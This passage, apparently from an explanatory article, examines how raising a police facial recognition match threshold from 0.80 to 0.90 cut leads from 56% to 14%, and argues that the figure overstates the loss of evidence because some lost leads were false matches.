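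The fall from 56% to 14% may overstate the loss of evidence, because its denominator is all searches, including those for people who aren't in the database. Some of the lost leads must have been false. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 7 percentage points, although the volunteers' photographs were generally clearer than security camera images are likely to be. To measure the loss of evidence, the forces would need to know how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.
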